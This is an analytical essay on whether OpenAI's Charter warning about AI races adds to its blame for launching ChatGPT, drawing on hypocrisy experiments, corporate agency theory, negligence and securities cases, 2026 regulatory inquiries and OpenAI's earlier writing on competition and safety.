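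The psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand ran five experiments on what people dislike about hypocrites, reported in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). They suspected that people object mainly to a false signal. Somebody who condemns cheating leads others to believe that he doesn't cheat, and if he does cheat, he has misled them.

In the first experiment in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 people read four short stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. Sometimes the character they later rated condemned the misconduct, and sometimes another character did. Participants thought better of a character who had condemned it, but only if they had no information about his own behaviour. In the second experiment, condemning misconduct improved a character's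 reputation more than saying outright that he didn't do it himself.

The third experiment resembles the comparison between the two laboratories. Its 451 participants read about characters who did something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some characters (the hypocrites) had just said that it was wrong, some (the liars) had claimed that they didn't do it, and some had said nothing. On a scale where higher numbers meant a better opinion, the silent characters averaged about 45, the liars 36 and the hypocrites 32. They had all done the same thing, so the hypocrites lost about 13 points because of what they had said. The difference between hypocrites and liars is less certain, because it didn't appear reliably in a replication with 338 people, although the large gap between hypocrites and silent characters did.

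In the fourth experiment, some characters condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the fifth experiment, confessing to a different but equally serious wrong did not help a character, because it left the false impression that they avoided the behaviour they condemned.

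These results suggest that the outspoken laboratory could have avoided the extra blame by adding one sentence to its warning to admit that its own products might help start a race. They also suggest that the effect of an admission depends on what the laboratory admits. OpenAI was frank about wrong answers and harmful replies when it announced ChatGPT, but that would not have changed the mind of someone who believed it would be careful about races.

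However, the stories differ from the launch in ways that favour OpenAI. The characters condemned an act and soon afterwards did it themselves in private. OpenAI expressed concern about a race, which several companies would create together, and few people would call someone a hypocrite for worrying about traffic jams and then driving to work. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT publicly, years after expressing that concern.

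A preprint on climate hypocrisy comes somewhat closer, because climate change also has many contributors. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies with 962 participants. Participants blamed a person more for the same environmentally damaging act if he had spoken up for protecting the climate than if he had said nothing. The penalty was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite belonged to the participant's own political side. The penalty therefore seems to depend partly on who is judging, and people who care about AI safety may not be the harshest judges of the outspoken laboratory. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, also concluded that people sometimes judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers and sometimes don't.

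In *Why Do People Hate Hypocrisy?*, Westacott doubts that we usually hate the hypocrisy itself. He calls it a relatively harmless failing, without the obvious victim that cruelty or treachery has. The outspoken laboratory fits this description so far, because any people its hurried race may harm would also be harmed if a quiet laboratory ran the same race. Critics who think the warning itself wronged someone need to identify who that was.

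### Gains from a reputation for care

The victims could be the people who gave the outspoken laboratory something because of its warning. A researcher who feared AI races might have taken a lower salary to work there, donors might have given money, and officials might have watched it less closely. If the laboratory then behaved just like the quiet one, it kept benefits it had obtained on false terms. A café that sells ordinary eggs as free-range wrongs its customers in the same way, even if the eggs taste the same and the hens are no worse off than those that supply the café next door.

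One theory holds that people see hypocrisy when somebody enjoys moral benefits they don't deserve, even if they have deceived no one. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* describes seven experiments on the theory. One undeserved benefit is feeling more virtuous than one's behaviour merits, so the theory predicts that a person can seem hypocritical for using private good deeds to feel less guilty about public sins. On this theory, if the outspoken laboratory's staff felt better about hurrying because they worked for a company with a charter, the laboratory could be open to criticism even if no outsider had ever believed its warning.

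The theory of costly signals, which hurt the sender if it backs down, helps explain how much people should trust a warning. CSET distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly, and the table applies each to a lab that wants people to believe it will avoid a race.

| Mechanism | When the laboratory pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it goes back on a public commitment | Publishing a pledge to test its models |
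| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building a testing facility |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Submitting to continuing checks by outsiders |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

A laboratory can publish a warning to commit itself to acting carefully. Warnings are easy to write, so one is credible only to the extent that the laboratory would be penalized for ignoring it. Suppose that a reputation for care is worth $100 million to a laboratory, and that the public has a one-in-four chance of noticing if the laboratory is careless. If the penalty for being caught is $200 million, a careless laboratory that publishes a warning gains $100 million and expects to lose $50 million, so it will publish. A careful laboratory will publish too, and readers can't tell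 them apart. If the penalty is more than $400 million, a careless laboratory does better not to publish, so readers can treat a warning as evidence that the laboratory is careful.

The public has a practical reason to blame the outspoken laboratory more, because a laboratory's warnings are worth reading only if it faces consequences for not living up to them. But this is a reason to adopt the practice of blaming such laboratories more, and doesn't by itself tell us how guilty anyone is. A council can be right to impose a heavy fine for parking in an ambulance bay without thinking that everyone who parks there is seriously at fault.

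The laboratory would have a poor defence if it replied that no sensible person would have relied on its warning. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, does give readers a reason to be wary. The paper argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave accordingly. Statements a company can make without changing much of what it does therefore deserve little trust. But a company that misleads people isn't excused because they should have been more careful.

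Rosenstock also warns against assuming that a misleading signal was meant to mislead. The outspoken laboratory may have believed its warning when it published it and changed its mind later. Its employees would then have no complaint about how it recruited them, but they could still expect it to tell them about the change so that they could decide whether to stay.

The benefit answer works only if the laboratory gained something because of the warning, which may be hard to prove. Researchers also join laboratories for the salary, the computers and the famous colleagues, and the quiet laboratory could offer all of those.

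### The policies that an organisation adopts

A person can say she believes something when she privately doesn't. A company has no private thoughts to compare with its public statements, so some philosophers treat its formally adopted policies as part of what it thinks.

Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure. It consists of roles that determine who may decide what, and rules, including the corporation's basic policies, for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. French thought that when employees make a decision through this structure and in line with those policies, the corporation itself has acted for its own reasons. On his view, a charter helps determine the corporation's reasons, because it is part of what makes a decision the corporation's.

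Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They showed that an organisation can't always form its views by counting its members' votes. Suppose a laboratory's three directors agree that they should hold back a chatbot if it would feed a race and such a race would be dangerous, and otherwise release it.

| | Would the launch feed a race? | Would such a race be dangerous? | Should we hold back? |
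|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. Two of the three directors think the launch would feed a race, two think such a race would be dangerous, and two want to release the chatbot anyway. To act on a coherent set of views, the laboratory has to let some of its answers settle the others, and it may then reach a conclusion that most of its directors reject. List and Pettit concluded that a group can have beliefs and intentions that aren't simply those of its members.

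This makes the outspoken laboratory's warning matter in a way that private worries can't. Everyone at the quiet laboratory may be afraid of races, but only the outspoken laboratory has adopted a view about them as an organization. It still holds that view after the directors who voted for it have left, unless their successors change it. If both laboratories launch a chatbot that is likely to feed a race, the outspoken one acts against its own belief, while the quiet one acts only against its employees' beliefs.

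If acting against one's own judgement is especially blameworthy, as it is on Rosen and Zimmerman's strict view, a laboratory that has warned about races could be considerably more to blame for joining one. But the laboratory has adopted only a concern about races, and it can keep that concern while deciding that a particular launch is worth the risk. To show that it acted against its judgement, critics would need to show that it had also concluded the launch wasn't worth the risk.

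An organisation can also adopt a policy without using it. If a shop's handbook puts the customer first but its owner promotes the managers who overcharge the most, overcharging is the shop's real policy. Similarly, if nobody at the outspoken laboratory ever consulted the warning when making a decision, it is doubtful that the laboratory believed it. That might clear the laboratory of acting against its beliefs, but would make it look guilty of pretence. Critics can't make both charges about the same period, because the first requires evidence that the warning guided decisions and the second requires evidence that it didn't.

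### How people blame and how they should

Court cases provide some evidence about how people treat companies they expected better of. In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) studied discrimination suits that employees brought against large American companies. Juries decided 556 of these cases between 1998 and 2008 and found the company liable in 297.

If a jury in such a case finds that the company discriminated, it decides how much the company must pay. Part of the payment compensates the employee for her losses. The jury can also add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and express society's disapproval. Jurors have much more discretion over punitive damages, so these are a reasonable measure of how severely they judge the company.

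McDonnell and King measured a company's general status by its score in *Fortune*'s survey of admired companies, and its reputation as an employer by *Fortune*'s list of the best companies to work for. They compared companies one standard deviation above the average with companies one standard deviation below it. Juries were about 10% less likely to find a high-status company liable than a low-status one, while a reputation as a good employer made no clear difference. But when a jury did find a company liable, a good reputation meant higher punitive damages. The table shows the amounts that McDonnell and King's statistical model predicts.

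| | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| General status | $1.32 million | $3.10 million |
| Reputation as an employer | $1.28 million | $3.56 million |

The model controls for each company's size and profits, so the difference isn't just that juries take more from rich companies. A high-status company that went before a jury had a better chance of winning, but its expected punitive damages were still roughly twice those of a low-status one. McDonnell and King's explanation is that jurors expect good behaviour from companies they admire, so they give those companies the benefit of the doubt while the facts are uncertain but feel betrayed once wrongdoing is clear.

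They also speculate that jurors often learn that a company is a good employer only when the employee's lawyers bring it up to argue for a heavier punishment. Critics of OpenAI use the Charter in a similar way. Most people who used ChatGPT in 2022 had probably never heard of the Charter, and many of those who know of it now must have learned about it from a critic.

The study measures admiration, though, and people can admire a company as an employer even if it has never published anything about discrimination. The outspoken laboratory differs from the quiet one in what it said, and may not have been any more popular. The study therefore supports the general idea that people judge more severely when their expectations are disappointed, but it doesn't show that a professed standard has this effect.

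It also does not show that the jurors were right. People's reactions to hypocrisy are sometimes hard to justify. Dong et al. (2021) found that people judged hypocrites more harshly if they seemed competent, even at something unrelated to the hypocrisy. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* describes six studies in which 3,545 participants judged people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and then lied, more harshly than people who condemned all lying and lied anyway. Similarly, the public might prefer a laboratory that condemned racing and raced anyway to one that had written that it would race when necessary and then did. It would be perverse to conclude that the candid laboratory deserves more blame.

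Some reactions look more reasonable than others. Participants forgave hypocrites who had admitted the relevant fault, which suggests that they were responding to deception, not just inconsistency. Most of us, on reflection, think we should hold deception against people. But a company's general competence or political side has no obvious bearing on how much blame it deserves for starting a race. The experiments are therefore most useful to critics when the results support a reason the critics could defend without them.

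### What would have to be true of OpenAI

The real OpenAI resembles the outspoken laboratory in having published the warning, but each answer needs more than that.

| Answer | What would have to be true of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Promise | It assured particular people that it would do something about races, or at least consider them, and then didn't, without their consent |
| Knowledge | The people who approved the launch knew that it might feed a race, or would have known if they had taken the Charter seriously |
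| Hypocrisy | The Charter gave a false impression of how OpenAI would behave, and OpenAI didn't correct it |
| Benefit | Employees, donors or officials gave it something because of the warning, and it kept this after falling short |
| Identity | The warning was still a working policy in November 2022, and the launch went against it |

The knowledge answer holds only if the launch was dangerous, since a harmless act needs no excuse, but the promise and benefit answers can hold either way. Even if Google would have hurried just as much without ChatGPT, an employee who had turned down a better-paid job because of the Charter could still complain that OpenAI never asked whether its launch would contribute to a race.

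## The case that professed standards add little to blame

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the Charter adds little to whatever blame OpenAI deserves for launching ChatGPT. If two laboratories released the same free chatbot, and rivals rushed just as much in response to each, someone later harmed by a carelessly built AI system would have no reason to care whether the laboratory that started the rush had once published a warning about races.

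### Equal risk and equal blame

On this view, blame should depend on how much danger an agent creates for others and how much care it takes to reduce that danger. Suppose two men drive at 50 miles an hour through a village with a limit of 30, and one has a sticker on his car asking other motorists to slow down for children. If a police officer gave him a bigger fine than the other man, she would be punishing him for the sticker, which doesn't make his driving more dangerous.

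A laboratory shouldn't be blamed less because it never warned about races. It may have said nothing because it hadn't thought of the danger, or because its lawyers told it to keep its worries private, and neither is a reason for leniency. If stating a concern increased blame, a laboratory could reduce its blame for a risky product by deleting a page from its website before the launch.

Critics can answer that the man with the sticker had thought about children and drove fast anyway, but a father with no sticker who sped after worrying about children all day would be just as bad.

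The equal-risk argument is sound, but it concerns only the difference in blame between the two laboratories. Someone who thinks the launch was reckless can accept it and still conclude that the laboratory that professed no standards has been blamed too little.

The argument also assumes that the warning did not itself make the launch more dangerous, but a public show of care sometimes increases danger because people rely on it. In the 1920s the Erie Railroad kept a watchman at a road crossing in Cleveland. One day he gave no warning, and a train hit a truck carrying a man named Stewart, who knew about the watchman and had counted on him. Stewart would have looked for the train if the crossing had never had a watchman. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a federal appeals court upheld his damages. It reasoned that even if the railway had no duty to post a watchman, people who knew of him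 would take his absence as a sign that the line was clear.

A laboratory's warning could have the same effect if it led officials to watch the laboratory less closely, or if rivals moved slowly because they expected the laboratory to do so too. There isn't much sign of either before November 2022. Few officials were watching any AI laboratory closely, and Google had its own reasons for holding back its chatbots, including fear of bad publicity. So the two laboratories' launches were probably about equally risky, though this conclusion applies to 2022 and wouldn't hold for every company with a charter.

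### Standards above ordinary duty

A woman resolves to give a third of her income to charity but gives only a quarter. She has fallen short of her own standard, but it would be perverse to blame her more than a neighbour who gives nothing. Philosophers call acts like hers supererogatory: good, but beyond what duty requires. If avoiding an AI race is supererogatory, OpenAI did nothing wrong by failing to avoid one, so there is no blame for the Charter to increase.

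American courts face a similar question when a company breaks its own safety rules and someone is hurt. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's manuals required employees to deal with spills at once and never leave one unattended, though witnesses disagreed about whether those rules covered the garden area. The trial judge told the jurors that breaches of the manuals were evidence of what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. The jurors assessed Wright's damages at $600,000 and took off 30% for her own carelessness.

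Indiana's Supreme Court unanimously ordered a new trial in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright*. Writing for the court, Boehm (2002) found two mistakes in the judge's instruction. First, a company's rules may go beyond what it considers ordinary care, since a shop might want dry floors only to look tidy or to protect its stock. Second, even if the manuals did show what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care, the jury had to compare the store's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person, not with Wal-Mart's own view. A company therefore can't defend careless conduct by saying it believed it was careful, nor is it negligent merely because it fell short of a higher standard it had set for itself.

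The jurors could still see the manuals. They could treat the rules as evidence about what was reasonable, but not as the legal standard.

New York's highest court took a harder line in a case about the Metropolitan Opera. In December 2001 Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease, returned late from an intermission, after the lights had gone down. He lost his balance and fell onto Estelle Gilson, who had stepped into the aisle to let him pass. She fell down four steps into the balcony railing. The opera's guidelines required staff to escort people to their seats with flashlights when the lights were low, but nobody had escorted Taitt. Writing for a six-to-one majority in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, Ciparick (2005) held that the guidelines went beyond ordinary care and so could not be a basis for liability. In New York, breaking an internal rule that demands more than ordinary care isn't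 even evidence of negligence. The court said so again in 2016, according to the New York Appellate Digest, in a case about a youth hockey association that had failed to eject abusive spectators under its "Zero-Tolerance" policy.

Judge G. B. Smith dissented in *Gilson*. He thought the guidelines showed that the opera recognised the importance of a flashlight, and he wanted a jury to decide whether its staff had acted reasonably in letting an infirm man into a dark auditorium. Critics of OpenAI can similarly use the Charter as evidence that the people who wrote it foresaw the danger, without claiming that it created a duty.

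These cases also differ from OpenAI's in a way that favours the critics. Neither Wright nor Gilson claimed to have relied on the staff rules, whereas OpenAI addressed its Charter to the public. The lower court in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, the New York Appellate Division, held that breaking a rule stricter than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence, "at least where there is no showing of detrimental reliance". Someone harmed by relying on the rule, as Stewart was by relying on the watchman, might therefore have had a better claim.

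### Whether avoiding a race is an ordinary duty

The supererogation argument works only if ordinary morality doesn't require an AI company to avoid a race. There is a fair case that it doesn't. Google's executives decided to hurry Google's reviews, and we don't usually hold one company responsible for another's carelessness. Ciparick gave a related reason for ruling against Gilson, which was that courts are reluctant to make anyone liable for failing to control other people, partly because such liability might have no limit. Successful products often make competitors hurry, and we don't expect a phone manufacturer to hold back a good phone in case a rival skimps on testing its batteries.

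But failing to restrain people is different from prompting them to act dangerously. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station had a disc jockey drive around the city while it broadcast his location and offered cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another motorist off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because it could have foreseen that young listeners would drive like this.

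The station objected that a department store would then be liable if a shopper got hurt rushing to a sale. The court answered that the contest differed from an ordinary offer of something in short supply because the station had created a "competitive scramble" on the public roads and encouraged it with live broadcasts.

ChatGPT's launch looks more like the sale, because OpenAI offered its rivals no prize, gave no running commentary, and expected a modest audience. But the stakes strengthen the case for blame, if one accepts OpenAI's own view that a race to AGI could leave too little time for safety. A shopkeeper who had reason to think a sale would end in a deadly car chase couldn't defend himself by pointing out that sales are normal.

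An AI company's ordinary duty seems to include asking whether a launch will push rivals into something dangerous, and choosing a less provocative way of doing the same thing if that would sacrifice little. It probably doesn't include giving up a valuable product. Ceasing to compete and helping a rival instead, as OpenAI promised to do in certain circumstances, goes well beyond ordinary duty, so the supererogation argument is strong for the stop-and-assist commitment. It is weaker for the warning, because taking races seriously when making large decisions is roughly what any careful company in the field ought to do anyway.

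If ordinary duty already required OpenAI to think about races, it required the same of the quiet laboratory. Critics can then say that OpenAI did wrong if it never considered the matter, but they can't say that it also wronged someone by departing from the Charter unless the Charter was a promise. The woman who gives a quarter of her income, for example, wrongs a hospice if she had promised it the full third and it hired a nurse because of that promise. Negligence cases don't help critics show this second wrong, because the courts were deciding how careful people must be with strangers.

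### Codes of conduct in securities law

Investors sometimes sue a company for fraud because its managers broke its published code of conduct. They must show, among other things, that the company made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would have considered important. Courts have mostly found that codes of conduct don't qualify.

Shareholders of the computer company Hewlett-Packard sued for securities fraud after its chief executive, who had publicly praised the company's high standards, broke its code of ethics. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the shareholders had failed to state a claim. The court considered such a code inherently aspirational. A company publishes one to tell its staff how they ought to behave, not to assure investors that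 they all do. If courts treated codes as guarantees, almost any misconduct by a manager would become securities fraud.

The health insurer Cigna won an investor lawsuit for a similar reason. Its code of ethics included the statement that "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". In 2012 it bought HealthSpring, which sold insurance under Medicare, the American government's health programme for older people. Between April 2014 and December 2015, regulators sent Cigna more than 75 notices about breaches of Medicare rules, and in January 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The share price fell and investors sued. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (Cabranes, 2019), the federal appeals court in New York called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'", meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

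Cabranes contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar had told investors that it had pollution-control equipment installed and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The same court had treated those claims as assurances that could mislead, because they were so detailed and confident.

Other judges have allowed claims over less detailed codes. The jewellery company Signet stated in its code that it made employment decisions "solely" on merit, while investors alleged that sexual harassment and discrimination were common there, even among senior managers. When credible allegations came out, Signet pointed to its code to reassure investors. *Puffery or Not?*, a review of such cases by the lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen (2020), reports that the judge thought the code could mislead investors in those circumstances. Signet settled for $240 million. The broadcaster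 CBS had a "zero tolerance policy for sexual harassment" in its code, but another judge found that most of the code was puffery, in part because CBS hadn't used it to reassure investors about its executives.

OpenAI's warning resembles Cigna's code more than JinkoSolar's prospectus, because it expressed a concern without describing any team, test or procedure for acting on it. But the Signet case shows that even general words can become an assurance if a company cites them when asked whether there is a problem.

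Securities cases are only a rough guide to blame, because the courts were deciding whether investors could recover money they lost by trusting a statement. A ruling that no sensible investor would have believed a company's talk of integrity still reflects badly on the company. If OpenAI made the same argument, it would escape the charge of misleading people, but only by admitting that nobody should have believed its Charter.

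### The incentive to profess less

Boehm thought the Indiana rule was a good one because "it encourages following the best practices" without turning them into legal duties. If Wal-Mart could lose money in court over every instruction in its manual, it would have a reason to include fewer instructions, and more customers might slip. OpenAI's defenders can similarly argue that if critics punish a laboratory that published a warning and ignore one that didn't, the next laboratory won't publish one.

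Lightdale and colleagues gave companies advice of this kind. They told them to review their codes of conduct, because courts are less likely to accept a fraud claim when a code is broad and aspirational and consists of guidelines rather than mandatory rules. A company that followed this advice might behave no worse than before, but the public would find it harder to judge its behavior. The three lawyers also suggested that some companies warn investors that employees might break the code. This suggestion is more attractive because it gives readers true information and resembles the admission that spared the "honest hypocrites" in the experiments on hypocrisy.

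Aspirational talk, in which a company announces ideals it hasn't reached, may also improve the company. The organisation scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued this in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility. They started from the idea that talking is a way of doing things as well as describing them. An announced ideal gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to, and managers may slowly come to act on words they first used mainly because they sounded good. A gap between talk and conduct can therefore be a stage in getting better. Critics who demand that companies announce only what they already do may remove one of the pressures on them to improve.

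Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist known for his work on organisational hypocrisy, argued that talk can make action less likely. A company that can't meet every demand may give one group the words it wants and another group the action. A laboratory could in this way offer its worried researchers a charter and its investors a product. Winkler, Etter and Castelló, in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), thought that talk could make action either less or more likely. Managers may end up persuading mainly themselves, or they may leave room for critics to point out the gap between what they say and what they do.

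Both the hopeful account and its critics give some support to people who measure OpenAI against its Charter. If aspirational talk works because others hold the speaker to it, then answering every complaint by saying that complaints discourage ideals would stop it from working. An employee who reads the Charter's warning aloud in a meeting about a launch is using it for the purpose that Christensen and his colleagues had in mind. So is a journalist who quotes it after the launch, though the quotation can then affect only later launches.

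How severe the criticism should be is a separate question, which the earlier example of costly signals helps answer. In that example, a reputation for care was worth $100 million to a laboratory, and the public had a one-in-four chance of noticing if it fell short. Suppose a laboratory means its warning but isn't sure it can live up to it if rivals put it under pressure. It will publish the warning only if its expected penalty is less than $100 million. The expected penalty is the chance that it falls short, times one quarter, times the penalty for being caught. The table shows how likely failure has to be before the laboratory prefers to say nothing.

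| Penalty for being caught | The laboratory stays silent if its chance of falling short is above |
|---|---|
| $200 million | No level, since it gains by publishing even if failure is certain |
| $500 million | 80% |
| $800 million | 50% |
| $2 billion | 20% |
| $4 billion | 10% |

As before, a laboratory that never intended to take care stays silent if the penalty exceeds $400 million. A sincere laboratory with a 30% chance of falling short still publishes until the penalty reaches about $1.3 billion. An extra penalty between those amounts discourages empty warnings but not honest ones. The amounts are invented, and a careful laboratory might stop publishing at a lower penalty if it also feared unfair accusations. But the example shows that the incentive argument applies only to very heavy penalties for professed standards.

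There is little evidence about where AI companies fall in this range. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and OpenAI left its promise to step aside out of its new principles, so both now promise less than they did. Competition is enough to explain both changes, and nobody has shown that fear of looking hypocritical contributed to either.

### Deceptive claims and the 2026 inquiry

American consumer law is much stricter about public promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

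In 2014, for example, the messaging company Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had deceived users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to keep them. A company can lawfully offer a messaging service that keeps everything, so a rival that made no such promise would not have faced this charge.

Silence was therefore an advantage in that case, and it is hard to see anything unjust in that. The rival's users weren't misled. (The FTC can also treat leaving out an important fact as deceptive, so silence doesn't always protect a company.)

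In the summer of 2026, the FTC began an inquiry into AI companies that may cover some of their statements about safety. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. In October, Curi's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC had confirmed this. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relying on Axios's unnamed source, said the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials.

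As reported, the FTC's inquiry concerns the recent incidents and harm to consumers, not what OpenAI wrote about races in 2018. Marketing materials could well include safety claims, though, and documents about safeguards would help the FTC check them. The FTC hasn't announced any findings.

In the same week, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported that they accuse it of misleading parents about how safe ChatGPT is for children, among other things. These allegations concern a product and its users, and OpenAI has defended its safety measures. Arkansas is also asking the court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models until it has more safeguards. That is closer to the Charter's subject, but it is a requested remedy rather than an allegation.

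A deception case based on the Charter's warning would be difficult. Someone who wants a free chatbot to help with a job application is unlikely to pick one for its maker's views about AI races, and the warning contains no claim about the chatbot. The people it might have misled were deciding where to work or whom to fund, for example, and most of them were not consumers in the FTC's sense.

### A different kind of complaint

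The legal cases suggest a position between the two sides. A professed standard mostly gives people an additional complaint, of deceit or breach of trust, and has much less effect on how much blame the organisation deserves for the harm itself.

In the Signet case, a woman whose manager harassed her would have had just as serious a complaint if the company had never published a code. The investors would have had a much weaker one, since they were complaining that Signet had misled them. OpenAI's Charter may work the same way. Someone harmed by a rushed AI system can complain about the rush with or without the Charter, while a researcher who took a lower salary because of its warning can complain that OpenAI didn't mean it, or stopped meaning it without telling her.

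This position accounts for much of what is right in both cases. It explains why the quiet laboratory's silence shouldn't reduce its blame for the harm, and why the outspoken one may still owe somebody an apology that the quiet one doesn't. It also means that critics can't extend a complaint from the people who relied on the Charter to everybody else.

The argument fails when people's reliance on a standard adds to the danger. Stewart was in front of the train because he trusted the railway's watchman, so his injury can't be separated from the breach of trust. If the Charter had led a government to put off regulating OpenAI, it would have helped cause any harm that followed.

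The argument also fails if the people who approved the launch knew of the danger only from the Charter. The Charter would then have added to their blame for the harm itself.

Separating the complaints also doesn't tell us which is larger. If the launch helped cause a catastrophe, a few researchers' disappointment about the Charter would matter very little by comparison. If it only brought some chatbots out a few months early, breach of trust could be most of what OpenAI is to blame for.

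## What OpenAI knew about races before the launch

The people who approved ChatGPT's launch deserve blame for contributing to a race only if they knew or should have known that it might do so (the epistemic condition). That depends on what they could foresee in November 2022. The best evidence is what OpenAI's staff wrote before that month. Staff said more about it later, but those accounts need more caution because by then they knew how the launch had turned out.

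### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages. It withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a somewhat larger version while sharing the two largest with outside partners in AI and security.

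OpenAI did not list a race among the harms, but more than three years before ChatGPT it was already considering what other developers would do. It knew that some of them could reproduce GPT-2, and it hoped that holding the model back would give the field more time to discuss what such systems might do. When it chose which version to release in May, it considered how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar. It feared that they would spread a dangerous tool rather than that they would speed up their work. Greg Brockman and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's founders, commented on drafts of the announcement, and both still worked at OpenAI when ChatGPT came out.

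In a follow-up six months after the announcement, OpenAI predicted that the problems of large models would grow and that staged release and sharing with partners would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". ChatGPT's launch was not staged in this way, since anyone could use it on the first day. OpenAI could answer that developers had been using its language models for years, so the public launch was the last stage of a gradual release.

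In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive called the company's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment (Altman, 2026). If OpenAI's leaders already felt this way in 2022, it would help explain why they were relaxed about ChatGPT. It would not be a good reason to ignore races, though, because the worry about GPT-2 concerned misuse, which is a different risk.

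### The 2019 paper on competition and safety

That summer, three OpenAI researchers wrote directly about races in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They asked why companies that would prefer to build safe AI might spend too little on safety. By responsible development they meant testing a system, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it if it was too dangerous. This takes time and money, and a company loses the most by doing it when the first to release a product gains a lasting advantage.

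Companies in other industries spend on safety partly because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. Drug companies, for example, profit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by skipping tests, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers have made that too expensive. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and its developers may not know either. Many of the people it harms may never have bought it. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

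Without such limits, competition can reduce safety. Each company takes less care so that it can keep up with the others, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They end up in much the same order as before, but all are building riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which each company does what seems best for itself and all of them are worse off as a result.

Askell and colleagues described the choice with a simple game between two companies. Each can take care or cut corners. Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to its rival taking care. The company does better to take care if

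*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Here *a* is what the company expects to gain if it and its rival both take care, *b* if only the company takes care, *c* if the company cuts corners while its rival takes care, and *d* if neither takes care. Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0 and *d* is 4. The table shows how confident the company must be that its rival will take care, for different values of *c*.

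| Gain from cutting corners while the rival takes care (*c*) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 6 | More than 50% |
| 8 | More than 67% |
| 9 | More than 80% |

A company that is 70% sure its rival will take care would do the same in the first two cases but not in the third. A popular launch could therefore set off a race without making anyone less trustworthy. If executives at another company decided after ChatGPT's launch that getting ahead was worth 9 instead of 6, they would have needed much more confidence in their rivals to keep reviewing products at the old pace.

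Askell and colleagues did not limit this danger to the last years before AGI. They pointed out that AI development might be an endless "race to stay technologically ahead of competitors." They thought their analysis would still apply as long as several companies were competing, going first was at least moderately valuable, and no company had an unassailable lead. Their examples included facial recognition and self-driving cars. They quoted the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist another project, but only as one example of what a company might do about races.

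This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that its critics came up with the idea of racing over ordinary products only after ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected a race in November 2022. Askell and colleagues described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and noted research suggesting that companies often do better by entering a market late. In their account, a race starts when a company cuts its own safety work, not when it launches a popular product. They left the effect of particular technical developments on competition as a question for future research.

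They also admitted that their game was too simple because it treated every choice as deliberate. A company might "defect without intending to" because it failed to foresee what would happen if it spent very little on safety, which is close to legal negligence.

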